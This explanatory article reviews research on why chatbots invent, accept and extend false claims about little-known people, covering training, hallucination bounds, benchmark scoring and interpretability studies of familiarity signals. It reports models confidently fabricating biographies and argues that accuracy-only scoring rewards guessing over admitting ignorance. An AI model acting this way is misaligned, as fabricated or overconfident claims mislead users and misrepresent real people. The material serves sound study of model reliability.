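# Why chatbots accept and extend false claims about a person's life

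## What a chatbot draws on when it describes a person

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about some people much better than others. They rarely get Albert Einstein's birthday wrong. When asked about a local councillor or a retired engineer, they may admit they don't know, give a correct answer with little detail, or write a fluent biography with invented parts. Their responses are harder to predict when the user's question, or a web page they find, contains a false claim about the person. They may repeat the claim, build on it, hedge or refuse.

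Here, "model" means the trained language model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. "Chatbot" means the product that combines the model with the company's standing instructions and, often, a web search.

### From training text to an answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. In a training example from Hazy Research (2023), a machine-learning group at Stanford, the model is given "The early bird gets the" and is rewarded for guessing "worm". During this stage, called pre-training, developers repeat the exercise over an enormous body of text, adjusting the model's parameters as they go, and the model becomes good at continuing all kinds of text, including biographies. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists the company's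 sources of training material as the public internet, partner organisations, and its own users, human trainers and researchers.

A chatbot uses the same function to answer a question. The model produces one token, adds it to the text, and produces the next token from the longer text. TechRadar's *How does ChatGPT know so much about everything?* describes this repeating until a full answer appears. Every word of the answer, including any wrong one, therefore becomes part of the text the model uses to produce later words.

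Whether a statement is true affects this procedure only indirectly. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of research on fact-checking, points out that the training text contains errors and fiction and that training includes no explicit mechanism for telling them from facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace models' errors to fitting a model to the overall distribution of language. They do not attribute them solely to producing one word at a time, since human speakers do that too. They argue that errors would follow even if the training text contained no mistakes.

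Developers then turn the text predictor into an assistant through further training, called post-training, using example conversations and ratings of the model's answers. At this stage they can also train the model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information. Post-training removes some errors, such as popular misconceptions, but Kalai and colleagues stress that a good deal of confident guessing remains.

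### Learned memory and context

A model's learned memory, which researchers call parametric knowledge, is what it can state from its parameters alone. The parameters hold no separate entry for each person and no dependable record of where a fact came from. This memory stays fixed after training unless the developers train or edit the model again.

Everything else comes from the context, which is all the text the model is given when it answers. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), counts the user's prompt, the earlier conversation and any documents from the web as context. In retrieval, the chatbot searches the web or a document store and adds the results to the context. This doesn't change the model's parameters. The model predicts the next token in the same way, but from a longer text in which the user's assertion, a government register and a prankster's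 blog all appear together as words.

Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" for cases where a model's learned memory and its context give incompatible answers to the same question, or where either one contains incompatible answers. Xu and colleagues divide these conflicts into those between context and memory, those within the context, and those within memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses the same division two years later. A conflict within memory shows when a model answers the same question differently after the wording changes. Many claims about private people are uncorroborated, meaning that nothing in memory or context independently supports or contradicts them, so they produce no conflict.

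### A chemist who does not exist

Berit Halvacre is a fictional chemist who tests drinking water for a regional authority. Everything about her is invented to illustrate the problem, and the replies and searches below are not from a real chatbot. She has published two papers in a small journal, and her employer's website lists her among the staff. She has never won a national prize. The false claim is that in 2011 she won the national chemistry prize, which goes to one chemist a year.

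In the simplest situation, the model has learned nothing about Halvacre, the chatbot runs no search, and the claim comes from the user. The user may state it outright ("Halvacre won the 2011 prize; write her biography") or presuppose it by asking, "What did Berit Halvacre win the 2011 prize for?" Potts's *Presupposition* (2025) defines presuppositions as the pieces of information a speaker assumes, or acts as if they assume, for an utterance to make sense in its context. A presupposition can remain when a statement is turned into a question. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), "It's the knave that stole the tarts" and "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" both take for granted that there were tarts, although the question leaves the knave's guilt open.

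Human listeners usually accept information that a speaker takes for granted. If someone mentions "Fred's sister", a hearer who didn't know Fred had a sister will simply assume that he does. Linguists call this accommodation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it works only where the new information is not contentious or otherwise remarkable. A false claim that a chemist won a prize is unremarkable, so a person in casual conversation might well let it pass too.

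A careful researcher writing a woman's biography would not rely on a user's word alone that she had won a prize. He would ask where the user learned of it and look for the prize-giver's own list of winners. If he could not find one, he would write that he could not confirm the prize. He also would not deny it merely because he had never heard of her.

The chatbot's counterpart to "could not confirm" is abstention, which means saying that it does not know or declining to answer for lack of knowledge. It is not always clear what counts as abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models abstain when they should, also gives credit for pointing out a problem in the user's question, which is what the Halvacre question calls for. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, describes partial abstention, in which a model declines to answer and then answers anyway. "I can't confirm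 the prize, but it was probably for her work on water quality" would be an example. It sounds cautious but still gives the reader a new detail about a prize that never existed.

If the chatbot searches the web and finds one page that carries the claim, the claim still has no independent support. The page might be a local historian's honest mistake or a deliberate joke, like the article about hot-dog eating that a journalist made up to test chatbots. The researcher would want to know who wrote the page and how the writer could have known. He would also check whether other pages that repeat the claim had copied it from this one, because copies don't count as separate sources. If he used the claim at all, he would attribute it with a phrase such as "according to a local history site".

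In the third situation, the claim contradicts something the model learned in training. The model is unlikely to have learned anything about Halvacre that rules out the prize, since people rarely record the prizes a water chemist didn't win. The contradiction would more plausibly come from what the model learned about the prize. If the training text held many lists of winners, the model may have learned that somebody else won in 2011.

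When context and memory conflict, neither deserves automatic trust. Xu and colleagues name two main causes of such conflicts, outdated memory and misinformation in the context. Outdated memory would be a good explanation if the prize was awarded last month, but a weak one if it was awarded in 2011. In the 2011 case, the researcher would lean towards what he remembered, but he would check the official list before contradicting anyone, since the judges might have broken their own rule and split the prize that year.

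In the last situation, the model's memory holds nothing useful and retrieval brings back two documents, a newspaper profile that credits Halvacre with the prize and the prize-giver's list, which gives another name for 2011. The right response depends on why they disagree. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six kinds of disagreement between documents, and at least three could arise here. If one document is misinformation, a good answer identifies the correct one. If the two describe different dates, it makes clear which statement held when. If they concern two people with the same name, it says so and covers both. The researcher would consider much the same possibilities, give the prize-giver's list more weight than a profile written years afterwards, and report both versions if he could not settle the matter.

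### Inventing, accepting and extending

People often call every false sentence from a chatbot a hallucination, and this runs together failures with different causes.

A chatbot can invent facts about a person even when the question contains no false claim, as two tests by Kalai and colleagues show. In May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if the date was known. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They also asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of his dissertation. Each gave a plausible title and year, but none of the titles or years was correct.

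A chatbot accepts a falsehood when it repeats or relies on one that came from outside, such as Halvacre's prize. It extends the falsehood when it adds to it, for example by inventing a discovery that earned her the prize, a minister who presented it or a professorship that followed. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, gives an example in which a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. The sample reply accepts that the shop exists and extends the falsehood by praising its collection of novels.

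An instruction to use only the supplied documents might well stop a chatbot from adding a minister and a ceremony, but it would not stop the chatbot from repeating the prize if the documents mention it. Some automatic scores also fail to detect false claims that come from the source documents. Yang and colleagues report a measure called faithfulness, the share of a response's claims that the given evidence supports, and they state that it does not measure whether the claims are correct. A biography that copied Halvacre's prize from a false web page and added nothing could get a perfect score.

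Definitions of hallucination differ on whether the copied prize counts as one. Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, which would include the prize. Bang and colleagues compare an output with what the model had access to. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the context, and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data while the context neither supports nor refutes it. By these definitions the copied prize is not a hallucination, because it agrees with the context. They treat such errors as a separate problem, factuality. Their example is a model with training data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host after the Paris games have taken place. The answer is wrong but matches the training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that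 the definition has shifted over the years and that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures, so hallucination rates from different studies may not measure the same thing.

A middle definition works best for false claims about people. It defines a hallucination as a statement presented as true but supported by neither the facts nor the supplied sources. The claim about Halvacre's ceremony is a hallucination under this definition, but the claim about her prize is an accepted falsehood because the chatbot copied it from a page.

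### Why people are a hard case

Names are poor identifiers because different people can share one. Suppose a second Berit Halvacre, a textile designer, really did win a national prize in 2011. A chatbot that confused the two women would say that the chemist won the prize, even if every page about the designer was accurate.

Most people have also left little text behind, and distinction helps less than one might expect. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 36 models on 4,685 names of people and things. Each question gave a name with a short description, such as a job and field, and let the model answer "unknown" if it did not recognise the name. Another model judged whether the reply contained at least one correct, specific fact that nobody could have guessed from the description, so a fluent biography of the wrong person did not count. On average, 40 per cent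 of the models recognised an ordinary working researcher, and 12 per cent recognised a gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The rate was above 95 per cent for winners of the Nobel, Turing and Fields prizes, and 2 per cent or less for invented people.

The exact percentages depend on the wording of the question, as Li and Shi acknowledge, and their test left out web search. The ordering held up better, across rewordings and different judges. All nine of the competition and fellowship honours they compared fell below the ordinary researchers, apparently because a medal generates little text with the winner's name in it, whereas a named method or a well-known piece of software generates a great deal. Geography matters as well: computer scientists at American universities averaged 64 per cent, against 33 for those in China and 26 for those in India. A regional chemist could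 therefore win a real national prize and leave no trace of it in learned memory. The absence of the prize from a model's memory is thus very weak evidence against the claim. (Whether the model has an internal signal that a name is familiar, which researchers study under the heading of name recognition, is a separate matter from what it can recall.)

Finally, most biographical facts do not follow from one another. A model that has learned how English spelling works can spell a word it has rarely met, but no comparable rule lets it work out a person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues call such items arbitrary facts, and note that each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one. Halvacre is a chemist, so she probably studied chemistry. But a model cannot infer from her job which university she attended, whom she married or whether a jury gave her a prize in 2011, and many answers to each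 of those questions would look natural in a chemist's biography.

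## Why models guess about people they barely know

Most biographies give a birth date, a birthplace, a university and an employer, in sentences that would fit thousands of other people with the names and dates changed. A model's training text contains this pattern millions of times, but may contain Berit Halvacre's name only twice.

### The form comes before the facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked this imbalance while training small models only on invented biographies. They adapted a method from Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) to create a population of people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current home. A program wrote each biography by choosing a sentence template for every attribute, filling it in and shuffling the sentences. For example, James Frida Zhu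 was born in Shanghai, has a degree in statistics and lives in Cairo. None of his attributes can be inferred from the others, so a model that reliably completes "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in" must have learned that fact about him.

The team tested each model on sentence patterns it had not seen for that person, which ruled out word-for-word repetition. They mainly measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer, so lower is better. For comparison, they calculated the loss of an ideal model that has information about how common each answer is in the population but none about individuals. If birthdays fall evenly over 365 days, that "no knowledge" loss is ln 365, or about 5.9.

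The models learned in three phases. Very early on, they learned the general distribution of answers and reached the no-knowledge level. At that level, a model completes "is a native of" with a plausible city, in about the right proportions, whoever the sentence is about. The score then stayed flat for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. After that, the models began to connect each name with that person's attributes.

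Attention is the part of the network that carries information from earlier words to later ones. When the model predicted an attribute, attention at first gave little weight to the person's name, but that weight grew during the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues then trained a model from scratch, imposing on it the attention patterns of a model that had already passed this stage, and the plateau disappeared. Most of the delay apparently comes from learning to use the name.

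The results for people who never appeared in training matter most for someone like Halvacre. A model that has learned nothing about a person ought to stay at the no-knowledge level and spread its probability widely. Instead, as soon as the models began to learn about individuals, they also began giving confident wrong answers about strangers. In an invented example, a model that puts half its probability on one random birthday and spreads the rest evenly over the other 364 has an average loss of about 6.6, which is worse than the 5.9 it would get by treating every day as equally likely. The models were still less confident about strangers than about people they had learned, which fits with evidence that models carry an internal signal for familiar names.

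Real text also mentions a few people constantly and most hardly at all. When Zucchet and colleagues built a similar imbalance into their populations, the plateau got shorter, up to a point. They think the models used the frequently mentioned people to learn how to look up anyone's attributes. But the models were slowest to learn about the rarely mentioned people, and this determined how long they took to learn about the whole population. A model may therefore learn how biographies work from a few famous people without learning much about everyone else.

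The experiment's default model had about 44 million parameters (excluding those that encode the vocabulary), far fewer than commercial models have, and its training included no examples of saying "I don't know". The experiment is therefore good evidence of how guessing can start in pre-training, but it doesn't show how much guessing remains in a finished chatbot.

### Facts that appear only once

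Kalai and colleagues prove a related result. They first relate writing to a yes-or-no test of whether a statement is valid, where half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can be used to take this test by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. They prove that the rate at which a model produces errors is at least twice its error rate on this test, minus two corrections that are small in the cases that matter. A model cannot distinguish a stranger's true birthday from the 364 false ones, so the theorem implies a minimum rate of false birthdays in what it writes.

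The second step estimates how often a model will get a question about an unfamiliar person. It uses the paper's singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions that appear exactly once in the training data with a real answer, divided by the number of training examples, N. "I don't know" doesn't count as a real answer.

The reasoning is based on an estimator devised by Alan Turing, in which the share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the probability that the next observation will be new. If a fifth of the birthday statements in a body of text are about people whose birthdays it gives only once, then about a fifth of further birthday statements from the same source will be about people whose birthdays the text never gave. A model can only guess those birthdays or abstain, even if it remembers every birthday it saw.

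The bound for such arbitrary facts holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the model's error rate, min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), and δ measures miscalibration. In the paper's example, if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, one should expect a pre-trained model to hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. This figure omits the formula's correction terms, which are large when the training data are modest. With δ at zero, the minimum error rate in this example is just under 8 per cent for a million training examples and about 19 per cent for a billion.

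Much of the argument depends on δ, which is roughly the gap between the total probability a model puts on the answers it favours and how often the training distribution produces those answers. A model could respond "I don't know" about every stranger and never make an error. But it would abstain far more often than the text it learned from, so δ would rise and the bound would permit an error rate of zero. Pre-training discourages this, because a model with a sizeable δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. Pre-training therefore pushes models towards answering about as often as the text does, including about people the text never covered.

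The proof makes strong assumptions. It requires that the training text contain no errors and that each question have one correct answer, which can be written in only one way. Each answer must be drawn uniformly at random, independently of the others. The training examples must also match the kinds of questions users ask, in the same proportions, which Kalai and colleagues call unrealistic. They expect models to make more mistakes when the text contains errors, wordings vary, and the training examples differ from users' questions. The assumption of uniform chance suits birthdays much better than employers or universities, where a model can beat random guessing by naming a large one.

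In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a peer-reviewed version of the work published in *Nature* the following year, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted link between one-off facts and errors. They also note that models are notorious for inventing publications. Researchers list their publications on home pages, CVs and reference lists, so few should appear only once in the training data. This is consistent with the theorem, which only sets a minimum for errors, but it means that rarity can't be the only cause. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The same is presumably true of some well-documented facts about people.

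Kalai and colleagues argue that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when it is uncertain, so the bound does not support others' claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their paper describes a system that uses a fixed database of questions and a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but few people would want it as a chatbot. The bound applies to a calibrated model just after pre-training, and developers can change the model's behaviour afterwards.

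### Why test scores favour a guess

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when asked about people it barely knows, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing never scores worse than abstaining, however unsure the model is. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns 0.

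The 2025 paper "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With a target of 0.75, the deduction is 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which contradicts its own formula, and the *Nature* version has 3.) If a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, a random birthday guess now has an expected score of 1/365 − 3 × 364/365, or about −2.99. In general, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t.

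Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its grading scale might still place an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained hallucinations. Scoring this way can favor guessing, as two of OpenAI's own models show. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters of it wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but it scores slightly lower than o4-mini on accuracy alone.

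The 2026 article also tests how this affects a developer who wants to reduce guessing. The researchers added a simple check to four models, in which the model answers a question twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows the results when the question does not mention scoring. The article reports accuracy and accuracy minus errors. The error figures here are the difference between the two, so they may be off by a point.

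| Model | Correct, without check | Wrong, without check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removes about two-thirds of the errors and costs seven points of accuracy. Most people with a question about a private person would take that trade, but a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would mark the model down for it. When the researchers wrote the scoring rule into each question, the check improved the score of every model at every penalty they tried. (With no penalty, the model used its second answer to pick the better of the two and did not abstain.)

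When wrong answers carried a penalty of 3 or 9 points, and the question stated this rule, all four models scored below zero without the check. Answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. The questions cover many subjects besides people, and the comparison between models is loose because each ran on its default settings. Even so, telling these models the penalty for an error clearly wasn't enough to stop them guessing.

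Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, even with better models and web search, because some real questions have no answer that a model of any size could find. Many questions about a little-known person, such as a regional water chemist, are like this. For example, the chemist's birthday may not be listed anywhere. When a search finds nothing, scoring that counts only correct answers still favours making up a date over admitting ignorance.

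They also concede that users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it has to be, so a test that states a threshold is unlike ordinary use. They acknowledge that sorting every response into correct, wrong or "I don't know" excludes hedged answers such as "I would guess". Their framework counts a biography as one error whether it contains one false date or ten, although they note that degrees of hallucination would be more natural there.

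The claim that benchmarks cause guessing is also still largely an inference, though a plausible one. The SimpleQA experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a useful check, but it did not involve training two copies of a model, one under each scoring rule, to see which guesses more. Developers also choose which scores to pursue, and three of the four authors did this work at OpenAI, one of those developers.

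### Training on unfamiliar facts

The facts in post-training examples might also encourage guessing. Suppose a trainer writes an example conversation in which someone asks for Halvacre's birthday and the assistant gives the correct date. If the model learned nothing about her in pre-training, the example can't teach it to recall the date, but may teach it to produce a date for a name it doesn't know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary of the finding, simple fine-tuning on new information can lower the hallucination rate at first and raise it later.

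Zucchet and colleagues used fictitious people to test what such training does to facts a model has already stored. They took models that had learned about one invented population and fine-tuned them on another. Within the first few hundred steps, performance on the original people collapsed, and the models had learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. The models learned about the new people only after long training. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people caused no such damage, so the unfamiliar names were the cause.

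Attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse, which suggests that the models could still look people up but the stored associations had been corrupted. A much simpler network with no attention layers showed the same behaviour, which supports that explanation. Zucchet and colleagues then tried replay, which mixes some of the original biographies into the fine-tuning data. Replay helped the models recover the old facts and reduced the final loss of performance, but the early drop still happened. They suggest this is one reason developers seldom use fine-tuning to add knowledge to a model.

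### Models that refuse and models that always answer

The experiments on invented populations used small models. The broadest evidence on current models is the recognition test by Li and Shi described earlier. Its score, NameRank, is the fraction of the 36 models that recognise a name. The average is 0.40 for ordinary researchers and 0.12, or about four models, for mathematics olympiad gold medallists.

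The judge in that test, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, could use any information it had to reject a claim, but it gave no credit for unverified details, however plausible. Changing the judge changed the scores but not the order of the groups. On a smaller sample, Gemini credited 42 per cent of replies about ordinary researchers and 12 per cent of those about the medallists, while GPT-5.1 credited 18 and 3 per cent.

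Appearing in the training text is not enough for a person to be recognised. Li and Shi tested people listed as authors of the technical report on DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. Models whose training data ended before that date recognised 1 per cent of them, and models with later data recognised 12 per cent. This rise is weak evidence that the models learned the names from the report, because recognition of the comparison groups, people whom the text had covered for years, rose by 35 points between the same two sets of models. Recognition of people listed as contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, a safety document with a long list of names, did not rise at all. Models seem to learn almost nothing they can state about a person whose name appears once in a list.

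Models respond to such names differently. One cluster of models often chose the option "unknown", while another never did and always produced a confident-looking biography. Across all names, including those of software and other things, the models gave 128,349 replies that weren't refusals. In about a third of these, the judge found no evidence that the model knew the subject. Some of those replies were probably vague rather than false. But everyday questions rarely offer "unknown" as an option, so models may well invent more in ordinary use than they did in this test.

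The false biographies also look plausible. Li and Shi used a standard automatic measure of similarity in meaning to compare replies with a reference description. Replies that showed real knowledge averaged 0.88 and the rest 0.80, but the scores overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate the two groups. An invented life of a computer scientist still mentions the right sort of university and research, and a reader who doesn't know the person has little else to judge it by.

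The 41 invented people and artefacts that Li and Shi pooled had an average score of 0.01. This does not show how often models guessed, because a model that wrote an elaborate false biography of a fictional professor scored zero, the same as a model that declined. The low score shows that the judge rarely credited invented answers. Li and Shi add that the leading models and the more cautious ones almost never claimed to recognise the invented subjects, and that smaller models received most of the few false credits. Their paper is a preprint, and a coding agent planned and ran the experiments and wrote the text under their direction, so an independent replication would be useful.

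If some models write biographies of strangers, a user might first ask the model how well it knows the person. Li and Shi tested this with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They showed each model pairs of names with short descriptions and asked which one it knew more about, allowing "equal" and "neither" as answers. In 684 pairs of an invented name and one the model knew, the models chose the invented name only once.

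The models did less well with real people. When a model's earlier replies showed that it knew one of two people but not the other, it chose the one it knew 63 to 74 per cent of the time, chose the other 9 to 14 per cent of the time, and mostly abstained otherwise. Among names a model knew, its ranking had almost no correlation with the quality of its earlier replies (between −0.09 and 0.04). The rankings from the three companies' models agreed with one another at about 0.90. Li and Shi conclude that a model's answers about its own knowledge reflect how famous the name is in general.

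That conclusion may be too strong. Each model's record comes from a single reply per name, and the authors warn that these scores are a poor way to compare depth of knowledge across names. They also looked at 109 cases in which the model knew the less famous of the two names but not the more famous one. If only fame mattered, the model should have picked the more famous name. It did so in at most 9 per cent of cases and abstained in 35 to 64 per cent, depending on the model.

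## How a model registers whether it knows a name

Asking a model which of two people it knows more about tests only its written answer. Researchers can also measure what happens inside the model as it reads a name, before it starts to reply. A model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer holds a few thousand numbers for every token. If the model handles familiar and unfamiliar names differently, the difference should appear in those numbers.

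### Finding the signal in Gemma

Single numbers are hard to interpret, because each one takes part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the whole list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the model's activity at one token, each d is a pattern, which researchers call a direction, each a is that pattern's strength, and b is a constant. Training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing x closely and penalises it for every nonzero strength, so only a few patterns are active at any one token. Researchers then read the passages that activate a pattern and often find a common theme.

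The rest of the model might still not use that pattern. Researchers can test this by steering, which means changing the activity while the model runs, usually by adding a multiple of a direction (x becomes x + αd), and checking whether the answer changes.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used both methods on two of Google's small Gemma 2 models, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (2B and 9B). They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database, and asked the models for facts such as a player's birthplace or a song's artist. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest. They acknowledge that this sorting is rough, because a model can correctly guess some facts about a name it doesn't know.

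They scored every direction in every layer by how often it was active at the last token of an unknown name, minus how often it was active at the last token of a known one. A direction that was active on every unknown name and no known name would score 1. They ranked the directions by their lowest score across the four categories to find one that worked for more than basketball players, and left out any that were active on more than 2 per cent of ordinary tokens. They ran the same search in reverse for known names.

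The best directions were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name direction was active on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. The unknown-name direction was active on the nonexistent basketball player Wilson Brown, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the altered title "20 Angry Men".

As a check, the team used the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name direction was active on 53 per cent of them in Gemma 2 2B, 55 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 76 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model on which the team repeated the work. The known-name direction was active on 6, 22 and 13 per cent. The signal leans the right way, then, but it misses a lot: in Gemma 2 2B, at least 41 per cent of the new titles activated neither direction. (Some of the titles may have appeared in the training text anyway.)

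Ferrando and colleagues found almost no relationship between the directions and how predictable a token is, with correlations no higher than 0.07 on a broad sample of web text. They tested this because famous names are easier to complete than obscure ones, so the directions might have tracked only predictability.

### What steering does to refusals

Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in the base models, which have had no post-training, then tested them on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions about unknown names. The model refused some of these questions without any intervention, and nearly all of them when the researchers added the unknown-name direction. When they altered the parameters so that no part of the model could write to that direction, refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the chat model normally relies on it. Post-training seems to have built Gemma's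 refusals on a signal that pre-training had already produced.

Adding the known-name direction had a weaker effect, lowering the refusal rate only slightly. It could still change individual answers. For example, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but the steered model made up an answer.

The doses were large, about twice the usual size of the activity in those layers, and they didn't always produce a clean refusal. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model guessed Berlin. At a moderate dose of the unknown-name direction, it replied that it had no access to such information. At a higher dose, still within the range the experiment used, it called him a professional soccer player, although the players in the dataset are basketball players.

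Steering had less effect in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, adding the known-name direction did not reduce refusals at all.

The unknown-name signal also interferes with recall. When Gemma answers a factual question about a player, its early layers gather the parts of his name at the name's last token. Later, components called attention heads copy facts from there to the end of the question, where the answer begins. Ferrando and colleagues identified two such heads in Gemma 2 2B, which promote words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard.

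Both heads gave more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction to a known name reduced that attention, and adding the known-name direction to an unknown name raised it. The unknown-name direction lowered attention significantly more than randomly chosen directions did in nine of ten comparisons for Gemma 2 2B and all ten for Llama, but in only one of ten for Gemma 2 9B, where the second-best direction worked better. If the unknown-name signal came on by mistake for someone the model knows, it would presumably prompt a refusal and make true facts about that person harder to retrieve.

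### Claude's default refusal

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers built a more readable stand-in for the model out of 30 million features, which play much the same role as the directions in Gemma. They traced which features contributed to the next word, then tested this path by weakening or strengthening those features in the real model.

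In the researchers' account, Haiku declines to answer by default because a group of "can't answer" features starts out active when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates other features that suppress them. Michael Jordan's name does this, so Haiku answers that he plays basketball, but it declines to answer about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the model began to hallucinate about Batkin when the researchers injected signals suggesting familiarity.

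An unfamiliar name therefore activates a signal that promotes refusal in Gemma, whereas in Haiku refusal is on by default and the name fails to turn it off. Haiku's arrangement sounds safer for someone like Berit Halvacre, because a name that activates nothing should still lead to "I don't know".

But the default can fail when the name is familiar and the requested fact is not. In one case, the researchers asked Haiku about a well-known researcher's papers. His name was familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, but the model had no reliable memory of his work, so it guessed. This may help explain why models so often invent publications.

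It isn't clear how far this generalises. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and they describe their examples as a biased sample. They call the examples existence proofs, meaning that a mechanism operates in the cases they traced and may or may not operate elsewhere. The method also does not trace what causes the model's attention, so it could not have found the effect on recall that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma. Anthropic's later models may also work differently.

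The two teams used related but distinct methods to study models from different companies. Both found that a familiar name makes a model less likely to refuse, and that they could change whether it refused by intervening in the model.

### Familiarity by degrees

Both teams compared names that a model clearly knew with names that it clearly didn't. Many people, such as local councillors, fall in between. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) studied this middle ground with 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities and 240 invented names. The real ones were spread evenly from the least to the most viewed on Polish Wikipedia. All of them had an article there, so even the most obscure was better documented than Halvacre.

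Each of twelve models received a short question in Polish, such as "Who is X? Answer in one sentence." A probe, a simple statistical classifier, then used the model's activity at the question's last token to estimate whether the name was real. In the largest model from each of four families, the probe gave a real name a higher score than an invented one 86 to 93 per cent of the time. Spelling may explain part of this result, since a classifier given only the letters of each name did so 79 per cent of the time.

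In Bielik and PLLuM, two model families trained heavily on Polish, the scores also rose with page views. The average rank correlation, where 1 means that the two orderings match exactly, ranged from 0.28 to 0.57 across the models. In Google's Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, it was never above 0.11, even at 12 and 14 billion parameters. Further training on Polish text seems to account for much of the gap. The correlation was 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 in the PLLuM model built from it. A larger model doesn't necessarily separate obscure names from famous ones any better, and its training text seems to matter more.

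Brzezinka also repeated the steering test on Gemma-4-12B, using 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The steering direction was the average activity for the well-known group minus the average for the other two. Without steering, the model refused to answer questions about 24 per cent of the well-known athletes and 73 per cent of the obscure and invented ones. When Brzezinka pushed the activity far enough towards "unfamiliar", it refused for all of the well-known athletes. When he pushed it towards "familiar", the model refused for none of the obscure and invented athletes and wrote fluent biographies of them. Random directions of the same size produced broken text and no refusals.

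These effects are larger and more symmetrical than those in Gemma 2, but the test was easier in one respect, because Brzezinka estimated the direction from the same athletes he tested it on. He also applied it throughout the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can control refusals, but not whether it ordinarily does so in Gemma-4.

### When the signal changes nothing

Brzezinka then collected 1,600 answers from the largest model in each family, a quarter of them about invented names. Gemma-4-12B was the only one that ever refused. Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B answered every time, although the probe could separate real names from invented ones based on each model's activity.

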